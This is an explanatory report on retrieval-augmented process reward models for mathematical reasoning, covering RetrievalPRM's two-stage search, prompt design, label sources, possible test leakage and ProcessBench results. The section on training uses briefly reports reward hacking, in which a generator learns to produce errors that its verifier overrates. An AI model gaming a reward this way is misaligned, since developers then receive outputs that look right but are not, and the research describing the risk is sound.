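# Retrieving Reference Problems and Solutions to Guide a Reward Model at Inference Time

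## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to show one solved problems?

A reward model takes a problem and a proposed answer and judges how good the answer is. It is usually a language model with further training. Where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, researchers often call it a verifier. In this report, a verifier is any model that judges whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct, including an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge. The model that writes the answers is the generator.

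Trained verifiers learn from labelled solutions and tend to judge less accurately on problems unlike those they learned from. In one proposed remedy, a search program finds the most similar problems in a stored collection of solved problems and places them in the verifier's prompt when it scores a solution.

### One wrong step, three kinds of output

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give a grade-school problem that shows how verifiers differ. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but Tim saves 20% by bundling them. How much does Tim save by switching? A language model answered in five steps:

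1. Tim pays 60 dollars for cable.
2. Netflix costs 10 dollars.
3. The bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars.
4. Netflix and the bundle cost 10 + 8 = 18 dollars.
5. Tim saves 60 − 18 = 42 dollars.

Step 3 is wrong because it prices one service instead of two. The bundle costs 20 × 80% = 16 dollars, and the true saving is 34 dollars.

An outcome reward model (ORM) reads the whole solution and returns a single estimate of the probability that the final answer is correct. The ORM that Zhang and colleagues trained gave this solution 0.999.

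A process reward model (PRM) returns a number for every step. Zhang and colleagues ran no PRM on Tim's bill, so suppose that one gave the first three steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.05. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Here the product after three steps is 0.048, and no score for steps 4 and 5 can raise it. The step scores also identify where the solution went wrong, which an ORM cannot do.

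A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. On Tim's bill it marked steps 1 and 2 correct and step 3 incorrect, worked out the price of 16 dollars, rejected the last two steps as well, and answered "No" to the question whether the answer was correct. Its numerical score is the probability that it assigns to the word "Yes" at that point. Zhang and colleagues averaged this probability over 32 separately sampled checks and got 0.0015. Many later systems, according to Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, compare only the two candidate words:

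$$r = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

where each *z* is the raw score that the model gives to that word.

These types overlap, because "outcome" and "process" describe what the verifier judges, while "generative" describes how it produces the judgment. A classifier that outputs a number directly is called "discriminative" instead. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains generative verifiers of both outcome and process types: an ORM that outputs one Yes or No, a PRM that outputs a verdict for each step and one for the whole solution, and a PRM that writes a rationale before each verdict. A written check can also reach the right overall verdict but misjudge a step. On another problem from Zhang and colleagues, the generative verifier correctly rejected the final answer but wrongly marked as incorrect a step that added 4, 2 and 1.5 hours to get 7.5.

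### What the scores are for

The oldest use is choosing among finished answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a generator write many candidate solutions to each problem and kept the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues' generative verifier, with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator, raised the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 73% to 93.4%. Generators have improved greatly since 2021, and *GenSelect* (2025) cites work in which newer ORMs still raised generators' accuracy.

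A PRM can also score unfinished solutions, so a search procedure can drop weak ones early and use its computation on promising ones.

The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score becomes the reward, and the generator's weights shift towards outputs that earn high scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes learned reward models as a supplement to final-answer checks, which give feedback only once per solution. Verifier mistakes do more harm here than in best-of-N, where overrating a candidate spoils only one answer, because a generator in training can learn to produce the kind of error that the verifier overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of this problem, known as reward hacking, for generators that train directly on PRM scores. Most of the evidence still comes from mathematics, although *BioPRM* (2026), a step verifier for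 biological laboratory protocols, also mentions PRMs for science and medicine.

### Measuring error detection

Best-of-N accuracy depends on the generator as well as the verifier, so it is an imprecise measure of the verifier alone. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the verifier more directly, using 3,400 step-by-step solutions that twelve open generators wrote for problems from GSM8K, the harder MATH set, and two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, if there was one. The verifier must find that step or report that there is no error. Only the earliest error counts, because it is debatable whether the steps after it are correct. For example, step 4 of Tim's solution adds 10 and 8 correctly, but the 8 should not be there.

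The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Here *a* is the percentage of flawed solutions in which the verifier locates the first wrong step, and *b* is the percentage of correct solutions in which it flags nothing. One PRM in the benchmark's first round of results scored *a* = 29.8 and *b* = 86.3 on Omni-MATH. Its F1 is 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3) = 44.3, compared with an ordinary average of 58.1. The harmonic mean is low when either percentage is low, so a verifier that approved everything would score zero.

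The experts' marks on the steps, not the final answer, determine whether a solution counts as flawed or correct. This matters on hard problems such as those in Omni-MATH, where half of the 1,000 solutions reach the right final answer, but the experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of that half. On GSM8K, the figure was 3.5%. F1 measures how well the verifier separates correct from incorrect work (discrimination), not how closely a stated probability of correctness matches the observed frequency (calibration).

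### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar solutions

Data is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a verifier when it differs from the data the verifier was trained on. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In question OOD, the problems differ from those in the training data, as when a PRM trained on GSM8K and MATH judges solutions to olympiad problems. In step OOD, the solutions differ because they come from a different generator. Zhu and colleagues gave several models a puzzle about five numbers and the sums of their pairs. GPT-4o used analysis and calculation, a large Qwen model set up equations, and a small Qwen model gave a brief, incorrect enumeration. A PRM trained only on solutions in the first style may misjudge the other two.

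The 2024 ProcessBench results fit the first half of this account. The F1 score of Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM of that time, fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH. But the score of GPT-4o, which the researchers only prompted to act as a judge, also fell, from 79.2 to 53.5. Some of Skywork's drop is therefore due to Omni-MATH being harder. The rest looks like a failure to generalise, though the comparison cannot prove it.

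Evidence for step OOD is more indirect, since the headline ProcessBench scores pool all twelve generators. Zheng and colleagues, who built the benchmark, offer a mechanism. Many PRMs learn from automatic labels, which estimate how often a particular generator reaches the right answer when it continues from a given step. These labels depend on that generator's abilities, so they may be less accurate for another generator's steps.

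An earlier test suggests that PRMs have some resilience to new questions. Lightman and colleagues applied their PRM to more than 200 newly released exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest mathematics. Choosing among 100 candidates per question, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for their ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. However, the candidates came from the same generator that had produced the PRM's training solutions, so the test covered only question OOD, and a mild case of it.

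### Looking up similar cases

The obvious fix is more labelled data, but it is expensive. Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset required 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. Retrieval instead reuses existing labels.

It starts from a retrieval pool, the stored collection of solved problems. An encoder, which is a small language model such as Sentence-BERT, converts each problem in the pool into an embedding: a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The encoder does the same for the new problem. A program then compares the new embedding *u* with each stored embedding *v* by cosine similarity:

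$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. A value near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, a new problem at (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.99 to a stored problem at (2, 3) and of 0.14 to one at (3, −1). The program sorts the pool by similarity and returns the *k* highest entries, the "top-k", even if nothing in the pool is relevant. Retrieved text that looks relevant but is unhelpful or misleading is called a distractor.

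The retrieved cases then go into the prompt as in-context examples, worked cases that can change a model's output without changing its weights. The model now computes *p*(*y* | *C*, *x*), the probability of an output *y* given the examples *C* and the question *x*, instead of *x* alone.

The choice of examples can matter a good deal. *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3 on 100 factual questions. It answered 46% correctly with the ten most similar training questions in the prompt, and 31% with the ten least similar. On film reviews, GPT-3 reached 92.0% accuracy with retrieved examples in its prompt. Using the majority label of the nearest examples as the answer gave 50.2%, no better than guessing, so the model was not simply copying their labels. Randomly chosen examples already gave 88.0%, so similarity added only about four points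 on that task.

### Four things a verifier can look up

"Retrieval" can refer to different kinds of help. In the table, the reference solution is the true solution to Tim's problem, and the other entries are invented.

| Retrieved material | What it might be for Tim's bill | What the verifier must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reference problem: a different but similar problem with its solution and, usually, correctness labels | Two magazines at 8 dollars each, 25% off the pair; "8 × 75% = 6", labelled wrong | Recognise the same mistake in a new setting |
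| Reference step: a single labelled step from another problem's solution | "Two tickets at 15 dollars with 10% off cost 30 × 0.9 = 27 dollars", labelled correct | Decide whether the target step really is parallel |
| Reference solution: a known correct solution to the very problem under judgment | 20 × 0.8 = 16; 10 + 16 = 26; 60 − 26 = 34 | Compare, while allowing for other valid routes |
| Factual document: a text with relevant knowledge but no worked case | An article on how percentage discounts apply to bundles | Find the relevant fact and apply it |

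The most important difference is between the first two rows and the third. A reference problem shows how to judge work of a certain kind, whereas a reference solution gives the answer to the problem being judged. Even the ProcessBench annotators, who had doctoral-level mathematical training, hesitated over olympiad problems until the organisers supplied reference solutions. Verifiers commonly get this kind of help. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), for example, supplies the reward in training with generative verifiers that see a reference answer. A marking scheme, which lists what earns or loses points on one problem, also belongs in the third row because it is specific to that problem. A large gain from reference solutions is therefore weak evidence that reference problems would help.

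### From prompts to judges to process reward models

The method of Liu and colleagues grew into a field, which *In-Context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveys. In most of that work, the model received retrieved examples to help it produce an answer. In 2023, two competition entries instead gave retrieved examples to a model that graded answers.

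Plátek, Hudeček and colleagues (2023), in *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat*, asked ChatGPT to rate chatbot replies and retrieved similar rated dialogues for its prompt. Their team came second. In a follow-up test, examples improved ChatGPT's ratings of how appropriate a reply was, but retrieved examples helped no more than fixed ones. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.454 without examples, 0.614 with two fixed examples and 0.596 with two retrieved ones.

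Larionov, Viskov and colleagues (2023), in *Team NLLG submission for Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task*, used a far larger pool, about 1.5 million translations with human scores. For each new translation, their system retrieved the eleven examples whose source sentences were closest in meaning, discarded the closest in case it was the test item itself, and placed the other ten in the prompt with their scores. A language model then scored the new translation from 0 to 100. The best model, with 70 billion parameters, reached a Kendall correlation with expert judgments of 0.24 for English to German and 0.13 for English to Chinese (1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking, 0 none). A 13-billion-parameter model reached 0.07 and 0.04. For summaries, where the pool held only 100 examples and the prompt had room for three, the two models tied at 0.35. Larionov and colleagues reported no run without retrieved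 examples, so their results show that such a judge can work but not how much the retrieval contributed.

Both systems gave one score to a whole text. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to single steps with RetrievalPRM, a process reward model. Before it judges the next step of a solution, it receives reference problems and reference steps, both with correctness labels.

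## How does a retrieval-augmented reward model score a step?

RetrievalPRM builds a separate prompt for each step of a solution. The prompt combines the retrieved references with the solution so far, and a language model outputs "+" or "-". Zhu and colleagues give the example of finding how many seconds are in 5.5 minutes. The first two steps split 5.5 minutes into 5 minutes and half a minute, then convert the 5 minutes to 300 seconds. The model must now judge the third step, which converts half a minute to 30 seconds.

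### Finding similar problems

The first search compares the wording of problems and ignores their solutions. It uses the encoder Sentence-BERT, whose main advantage here is speed. According to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes the earlier model BERT about 50 million runs, or 65 hours, because it has to process two sentences together to compare them. Sentence-BERT processes each sentence once and compares the resulting embeddings arithmetically, which cuts the time to about five seconds. RetrievalPRM therefore needs to encode the pool only once, in advance.

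Principal component analysis (PCA) then shortens the embeddings by keeping only the directions in which the embeddings in the pool differ most. In its standard form, PCA first subtracts the pool's average embedding, and this alone can change the similarities a lot. Suppose the average is (10, 0), the new problem is at (10, 1), and two stored problems are at (10, 2) and (10, −1). The stored problems have cosine similarities of 0.995 and 0.980 to the new one, which are nearly equal because the large first number dominates all three embeddings. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, −1). PCA keeps only the second number, and the similarities become 1 and −1. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and seldom separate so clearly.

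*ReLLa* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2023), an earlier recommender system, uses the same sequence of steps, and four of its researchers also worked on RetrievalPRM. To predict whether a user would like a film, it uses PCA and cosine similarity to select the most similar films from those the user has already rated, and puts these in a language model's prompt instead of the most recently rated ones. PCA reduces the embeddings from 4,096 or 5,120 numbers to 512.

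RetrievalPRM copies the top *k* problems into the prompt, together with their solutions and the label of each step. In the example, the first reference problem is to find the number of seconds in 7.8 minutes. Its solution has two steps. The first, labeled "+", is that a minute has 60 seconds, so one should multiply by 60. The second, labeled "-", gives 7.8 × 60 as 46 instead of 468.

This neighbour helps because it contains the rule that the target solution needs and an example of an arithmetic slip. But it multiplies 7.8 by 60 directly, whereas the target solution first splits the minutes into two parts. Searching by problem wording cannot distinguish these two approaches.

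### Finding similar steps

The second search looks for individual steps within a small part of the pool. The program takes the *m* most similar problems, where *m* is larger than *k*, and gathers all the steps of their solutions in a temporary database. It then ranks these steps by their similarity to the target step, again using Sentence-BERT, PCA and cosine similarity. For the third step of the 5.5-minute solution, the first reference step converts 0.3 hours into 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes and is marked correct. The units differ, but both steps convert a fraction of a unit into the next smaller unit, so the parallel is closer than anything in the 7.8-minute solution.

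Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for searching problems first and steps second. One is that the same symbol can mean different things in different problems. The letter *p* may stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another, so a search through all steps at once could return steps that look alike but are unrelated. A shared symbol is more likely to have the same meaning in similar problems.

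This filter matters more because a reference step enters the prompt without the problem it came from. In the solution to Tim's cable bill, for example, the arithmetic in the step "10 × 80% = 8" is right, and the step is wrong only because Tim's bundle contains two services at 10 dollars each. Labeled "incorrect" and shown without the problem, the step would look like a claim that 80% of 10 is not 8. Restricting the search to similar problems makes such a step less likely to be retrieved for a problem where it doesn't apply, but the prompt still omits the original problem.

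The other reason is the amount of computation. A solution with eight steps needs one search for similar problems but eight searches for similar steps. The full pool contains roughly three million steps, if each automatically labelled solution has five. By contrast, if *m* is 10 and the pool has 20 five-step solutions to each of those problems, each step search compares the target with 1,000 candidates.

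### What the prompt contains

The language model receives one prompt for each step that it judges. Its parts come in this order:

1. general instructions, which ask the model to act as a mathematics teacher and explain the labels "+" and "-";
2. the reference problems, with their solutions and a label after each step;
3. the target problem;
4. the earlier steps of the target solution, without labels;
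5. the reference steps for the current step, each with a note on whether it is correct;
6. the target step, and the question whether it is correct.

The general instructions also tell the model to "try to answer yourself" if the references contain no relevant or helpful information. Some instruction like this is necessary because a top-*k* search always returns *k* results, even if none are relevant. Zhu and colleagues argue that the instruction lets the model decide whether to use the retrieved material, but they did not compare prompts with and without it, so it is unclear how far the model follows the instruction.

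When scoring a step, the model has to assume that all earlier steps are correct. This assumption fits the labels Zhu and colleagues use, which count step *j* as correct only if every step from the first to the *j*th is correct. If the first *j* − 1 steps are correct, judging step *j* alone gives the same verdict as judging the whole sequence. After a real error, the assumption is false and later scores have no clear meaning. ProcessBench, the test Zhu and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it requires finding only the first wrong step. But if the model misses an error in step 2, it still judges step 3 as though step 2 were correct.

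When the model scores step 3, for example, its prompt includes steps 1 and 2 of the target solution but reference steps only for step 3. Zhu and colleagues do this because the model is judging only step 3. Omitting the earlier references also keeps the prompt from gaining another set with every step.

RetrievalPRM needs a separate prompt for each step because part 5 of the prompt changes every time, so a solution with eight steps needs eight prompts. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained scores all the steps in a single pass over the complete solution. RetrievalPRM's prompts for a solution share a long beginning, so software that stores intermediate results can avoid some of the repeated computation. The references also make each prompt longer, which can affect both accuracy and the amount of computation.

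### From two raw scores to one number

A language model assigns a raw score, or logit, to every entry in its vocabulary. RetrievalPRM uses only the logits for "+" and "-" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1 with the two-word formula from the previous section, here with "+" in place of "yes" and "-" in place of "no". If the logit is 2.0 for "+" and 0.5 for "-", the step scores

$$\hat{y} = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.65} \approx 0.82$$

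The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 also give 0.82, since the gap is again 1.5. The references can influence the score only by changing this gap. The natural cut-off is 0.5, where the two logits are equal. If a relevant reference step widened the gap from 1.5 to 2.5, the score would rise from 0.82 to 0.92. If a misleading one changed the gap to −0.5, the score would fall to 0.38 and the verdict would change from "+" to "-".

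The formula's output always looks like a probability, but steps that score 0.82 are not necessarily correct 82% of the time. The formula also ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a model that put nearly all its probability on some third word would still produce a score from what remained for "+" and "-". Training on thousands of prompts that end in one of the two characters makes such a case unlikely.

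For the third step of the 5.5-minute solution, the output in the example is "+", which is correct. Zhu and colleagues also print the plain prompt for the same step, without references, and the output there is "+" too, so the example does not show a benefit from retrieval.

### Where the labels come from

The pool combines two datasets whose labels do not mean quite the same thing.

Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K, a dataset of about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, all from one generator based on GPT-4. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and reasonable. A neutral step is ambiguous, and may be subtly misleading or a poor idea that is still technically valid. The labels stop at the first wrong step, so a flawed solution from PRM800K can show a verifier where the reasoning failed, but not whether later steps are correct. Lightman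 and colleagues also favoured solutions that reached a wrong answer but got a high score from the best PRM of the time. This may be an advantage in a retrieval pool, because a verifier has already missed these errors.

The other dataset needed no human labellers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) sampled solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To label a step, they had another language model continue the solution from that point eight times, and they gave the step a positive label if at least one continuation reached the right final answer. They trained their own verifier with two special words for these labels, meaning "has potential" and "no potential".

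An incorrect step can still have potential. Suppose a step contains an error, but the model corrects it in 20% of its continuations. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so the wrong step will probably get a "+". The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If the model succeeds in only 5% of its continuations from a good step, the chance that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the good step will probably get a "-". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition introduces noise, but they found the labels useful for training. Many such mistakes can average out over a training set, but not over the two or three references in a prompt. RetrievalPRM's prompt also doesn't indicate whether a "+" came from a human labeller or from one lucky continuation.

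The size of the second dataset is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues describe it as 400,000 labelled steps, but Wang and colleagues report about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, each with several steps, so 400,000 looks more like a rough count of solutions.

The pool contains several solutions to most problems, so the top *k* entries might all be solutions to the same problem. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they handle such duplicates.

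The pool and the test may also overlap in a more serious way. The MATH problems in ProcessBench come from the MATH test set. To have more data, Lightman and colleagues put 4,500 problems from that test set into PRM800K and kept only 500 for their own evaluation. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, also trained a PRM on PRM800K, but first removed every problem that appears in the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues mention no such filter, either for the training data or for the pool. Without one, a search for some MATH problems would return the problem itself, and the verifier would see labelled solutions to the problem it is judging. This would affect the MATH part of ProcessBench, which makes up 1,000 of its 3,400 cases. The other three parts should be unaffected, since the pool draws on GSM8K's training problems and contains neither of the two olympiad sets.

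### Training with references in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues trained RetrievalPRM on prompts that contained references, so that it could learn how to use them. They did not just attach a search program to an existing verifier.

The reward model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open language model for mathematics with 7 billion parameters. Its training data was PRM800K, and Math-Shepherd's solutions served only as part of the retrieval pool. The model learned through ordinary next-word prediction to produce the right label given the complete prompt. It keeps the language model's original final layer, which many PRMs replace with a new classification layer. The two-logit formula is used only when the trained model scores new steps.

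Training adjusted a small fraction of the numbers in the model, through a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, which training can change:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank *r* sets how thin the two matrices are, and their product is scaled by α/*r*. Zhu and colleagues chose *r* = 32 and α = 64, so the product is doubled. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They applied it to two of the matrices in each attention block, the part of the network that determines which earlier words influence the current one. The model could plausibly learn to consult references there, although this choice of matrices is common in LoRA training.

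PRM800K is both the training set and part of the pool, which creates another risk of leakage. The search can match each training problem with itself. Unless that match is excluded, the training prompt may contain the step that the model has to judge, along with its label. The model could then do well in training by copying the label, which would help little when the pool contains only similar problems. Excluding only the solution being judged would not be enough, because PRM800K has about six solutions per problem and the others would remain in the pool. Larionov and colleagues faced a similar risk with their translation judge and always discarded the closest match. Zhu and colleagues don't describe such a rule, though they may well have had one.

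The preprint also does not state how many reference problems produced the main results, though it compares several numbers, including zero and three. It does not give the number of reference steps (*m*), the length of the embeddings after PCA, or the version of Sentence-BERT. Zhu and colleagues released the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with a one-sentence description that contains no settings. The paper appeared in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, with a slightly reworded abstract that describes the same two-stage search and makes the same claims.

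### Training with references and merely adding them

A developer who already has a verifier might hope to improve it by putting references in its prompt, without any training. The experiments with RetrievalPRM do not test this. To measure the contribution of retrieval, Zhu and colleagues removed references from both training and scoring, then compared the resulting model with the full version. There are four possible combinations:

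| | No references when scoring | References when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without references** | Zhu and colleagues' version without retrieval | An unchanged verifier with references added; not tested |
| **Trained with references** | Would show how far the model depends on them; not clearly tested | RetrievalPRM |

The lower left cell is uncertain because Zhu and colleagues compare different numbers of reference problems without saying whether they trained a new model for each number or changed only the prompts of an already trained one.

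Part of RetrievalPRM's advantage over the version without retrieval could come from differences in training, not just from the extra information available when it scores a step. RetrievalPRM was trained to compare a step with labelled examples, and its training prompts included problems and labels from Math-Shepherd, whereas the version without retrieval was trained on PRM800K alone. Training on longer and more varied prompts may itself make a model more robust, as Lin and colleagues argued for their recommender, which they trained on a mixture of ordinary prompts and prompts with retrieved items.

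Lin and colleagues treated the two uses of retrieval as separate methods. In one, they changed only the prompts given to a language model that had not been trained on the recommendation task. In the other, they also trained the model, keeping ordinary prompts in the training mixture to avoid overfitting. A verifier trained on such a mixture could be tested with and without references, so one model would fill the bottom row of the table. Filling the upper right cell takes even less work, because it needs only the verifier trained without retrieval and a new set of prompts.

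In their survey of process reward models, Zheng and colleagues, five of whom also worked on RetrievalPRM, list it among "architectural innovations". The network is an unmodified Qwen model plus the LoRA matrices, so the innovation is in the system around it. Because the pool is separate from the weights, a developer can add newly labelled problems at any time without retraining the model, although the model will have learned to use references from the old pool, with that pool's style and mistakes.

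## How much does retrieval improve error detection?

On ProcessBench, RetrievalPRM achieved an average F1 score of 65.8, compared with 59.9 for a version trained and tested without references. Zhu and colleagues also trained and tested a version with only reference steps, which scored 63.0, and one with only reference problems, which scored 65.0. Reference problems therefore bring most of the benefit, and adding reference steps to them raises the score by 0.8 points.

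F1 combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and the two did not always rise or fall together. The table shows each accuracy averaged over the benchmark's four problem sets. The last row shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a PRM that the ProcessBench team trained separately.

| Version | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | Mean of the two | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
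| No references | 48.8 | 78.4 | 63.6 | 59.9 |
| Reference steps only | 49.7 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 63.0 |
| Reference problems only | 54.0 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 65.0 |
| Both (RetrievalPRM) | 60.2 | 72.9 | 66.5 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 41.7 | 89.8 | 65.7 | 56.5 |

The last column averages four separate F1 scores, so it does not follow exactly from the columns before it.

### Choosing the baseline

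Zhu and colleagues compare RetrievalPRM mainly with other open PRMs. The best of these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, scores 56.5, which is 9.3 points below RetrievalPRM. Both started from the same language model and learned from PRM800K, so the comparison looks fair at first.

However, the two models differ in their output layer and training method, and only the ProcessBench team reports removing the benchmark's problems from the training data. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) puts that data at 264,000 examples. Zhu and colleagues' version without references matches RetrievalPRM in these three respects and scores 59.9. About 3.4 points of the lead therefore do not come from retrieval, leaving 5.9 that could.

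The choice of baseline also affects where retrieval seems to help most. RetrievalPRM's lead over the separately trained PRM grows with difficulty, from 6.4 points on GSM8K to 8.5 on MATH, 9.5 on OlympiadBench and 13.0 on Omni-MATH. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that retrieval helps with problems unlike the training data. But compared with RetrievalPRM without references, the gains are 9.0, 3.6, 4.4 and 6.4 points in the same order, with the largest on GSM8K, the easiest set.

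This may be because the retrieval pool includes GSM8K problems and the training data does not. For a GSM8K question, the search can therefore find close matches of a kind missing from the model's training data. Retrieval also helped on the two olympiad sets, which are not in the pool, but it seems to work best when the pool contains similar problems and the training data does not.

### Catching errors and rejecting correct work

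Adding reference problems raised accuracy from 48.8% to 54.0% on flawed solutions and from 78.4% to 82.2% on correct ones. A verifier that only became stricter would normally gain on flawed solutions and lose on correct ones, so the gain on both is the best evidence that the references gave the model useful information.

Adding reference steps had a different effect. Accuracy on flawed solutions rose again, to 60.2%, but accuracy on correct solutions fell to 72.9%, below its level without any retrieval. Omni-MATH shows the exchange most clearly. Accuracy there went from 43.2% to 52.8% on flawed solutions and from 73.4% to 62.65% on correct ones. The F1 scores are

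$$\frac{2 \times 43.2 \times 73.4}{43.2 + 73.4} = 54.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2 \times 52.8 \times 62.65}{52.8 + 62.65} = 57.3$$

F1 rose even though the ordinary mean of the two accuracies fell from 58.3 to 57.7, because F1 is a harmonic mean and gives more weight to improvements in the lower number. If *a* is the accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* the accuracy on correct ones, a small gain in *a* raises F1 (*b*/*a*)² times as much as an equal gain in *b*. At 43.2 and 73.4 that ratio is about 2.9, so a one-point gain on flawed solutions would offset a loss of almost three points on correct ones.

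The trade-off looks better when counted in solutions. Omni-MATH has 759 flawed solutions and 241 correct ones. With reference steps added, the verifier located the first error in about 73 more flawed solutions and wrongly rejected about 26 more correct ones. That is a net gain of about 47 right verdicts per 1,000, but it depends on Omni-MATH's high share of flawed solutions. If half the solutions were correct, the verifier would give slightly fewer right verdicts with reference steps than without them.

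*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the ordinary mean of the two accuracies alongside F1 and calls it balanced accuracy. On this measure, the versions with one kind of reference both score about 68, and the full RetrievalPRM system scores lower. The separately trained PRM scores 65.7, less than a point below RetrievalPRM, although the F1 gap is 9.3. This PRM is a lenient verifier, and F1 penalizes it heavily for missing errors. Balanced accuracy has a weakness too, since a verifier that approved everything would score 50, but the comparison shows how much of RetrievalPRM's F1 lead comes from a more even balance between the two accuracies.

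Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, show that this balance can shift without any new information about the problem. They made the language model Qwen3-8B stricter or more lenient as a verifier, meaning more inclined overall to reject or accept steps, by adding a fixed vector to its internal state at the paragraph breaks in its written check. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, steering toward strictness reduced missed errors by up to a third, and steering toward leniency reduced false rejections by more than half. Applying the stricter setting to every solution caught more errors but also rejected more correct work.

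Changing the prompt's wording can have the same effect. When Zhou and colleagues prompted the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to be more critical, its accuracy on flawed MATH solutions rose from 14.5% to 18.0%, but its accuracy on correct solutions fell from 84.2% to 58.4%. F1 still increased, from 24.7 to 27.5.

The version with reference steps alone was not stricter than the version with no references. Its accuracy was only one point higher on flawed solutions but eight points higher on correct ones. Steps may have a different effect when the prompt also contains whole problems, or the four separately trained models may differ in strictness partly by chance. Zhu and colleagues report one result per version, which is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

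### What the trade means for selection and training

In best-of-N selection, the verifier only ranks candidates and does not need to accept or reject them. If reference steps lowered every candidate's score by the same amount, the verifier might catch more errors and reject more correct work, but the ranking would not change. ProcessBench is also stricter than selection, because it counts a flawed solution as a miss if the verifier flags the wrong step. In selection, a low score is enough, even if the verifier flags the wrong step.

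Even a uniform shift can matter, depending on how the step scores are combined. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows the usual practice of multiplying the scores for some PRMs and taking the lowest one for others. Suppose a stricter verifier gives every step 0.90 instead of 0.95. The product falls from 0.90 to 0.81 for a two-step solution, but from 0.66 to 0.43 for an eight-step solution. Longer solutions therefore drop more, even if all their steps are correct. Taking the lowest score avoids this problem.

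Strictness matters when the verifier acts as a filter. Of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions, the version with only reference problems would accept about 177 correct ones and at most 431 flawed ones, while the stricter full system would accept 151 and at most 358. In the worst case, correct solutions make up 29% of what the first version accepts and 30% of what the full system accepts, so the stricter filter discards more correct and flawed solutions but leaves a barely purer set. If only one candidate is correct, the chance of losing it rises from about 27% to 37%. Losing a few correct candidates matters less when there are many.

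In training, rejecting correct work is harmful, as is overrating errors, because it discourages good reasoning. This is most harmful on hard problems, where the generator seldom succeeds. Some training methods reduce the effect of strictness. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *ScalePRM* uses, the generator writes several solutions to a problem, and each reward is compared with the group's average, so lowering all the scores by the same amount has no effect. But if the reward is a plain yes or no, a stricter verifier can reject some correct solutions that a more lenient one would accept.

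F1 is also an unreliable guide to how useful a verifier is in training. The best step verifier in *ScalePRM* gave only verdicts and scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while a counterpart that also explained each verdict scored 65.7. But the generator trained with rewards from the explaining verifier solved more problems, averaging 47.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the one trained with the verdict-only verifier.

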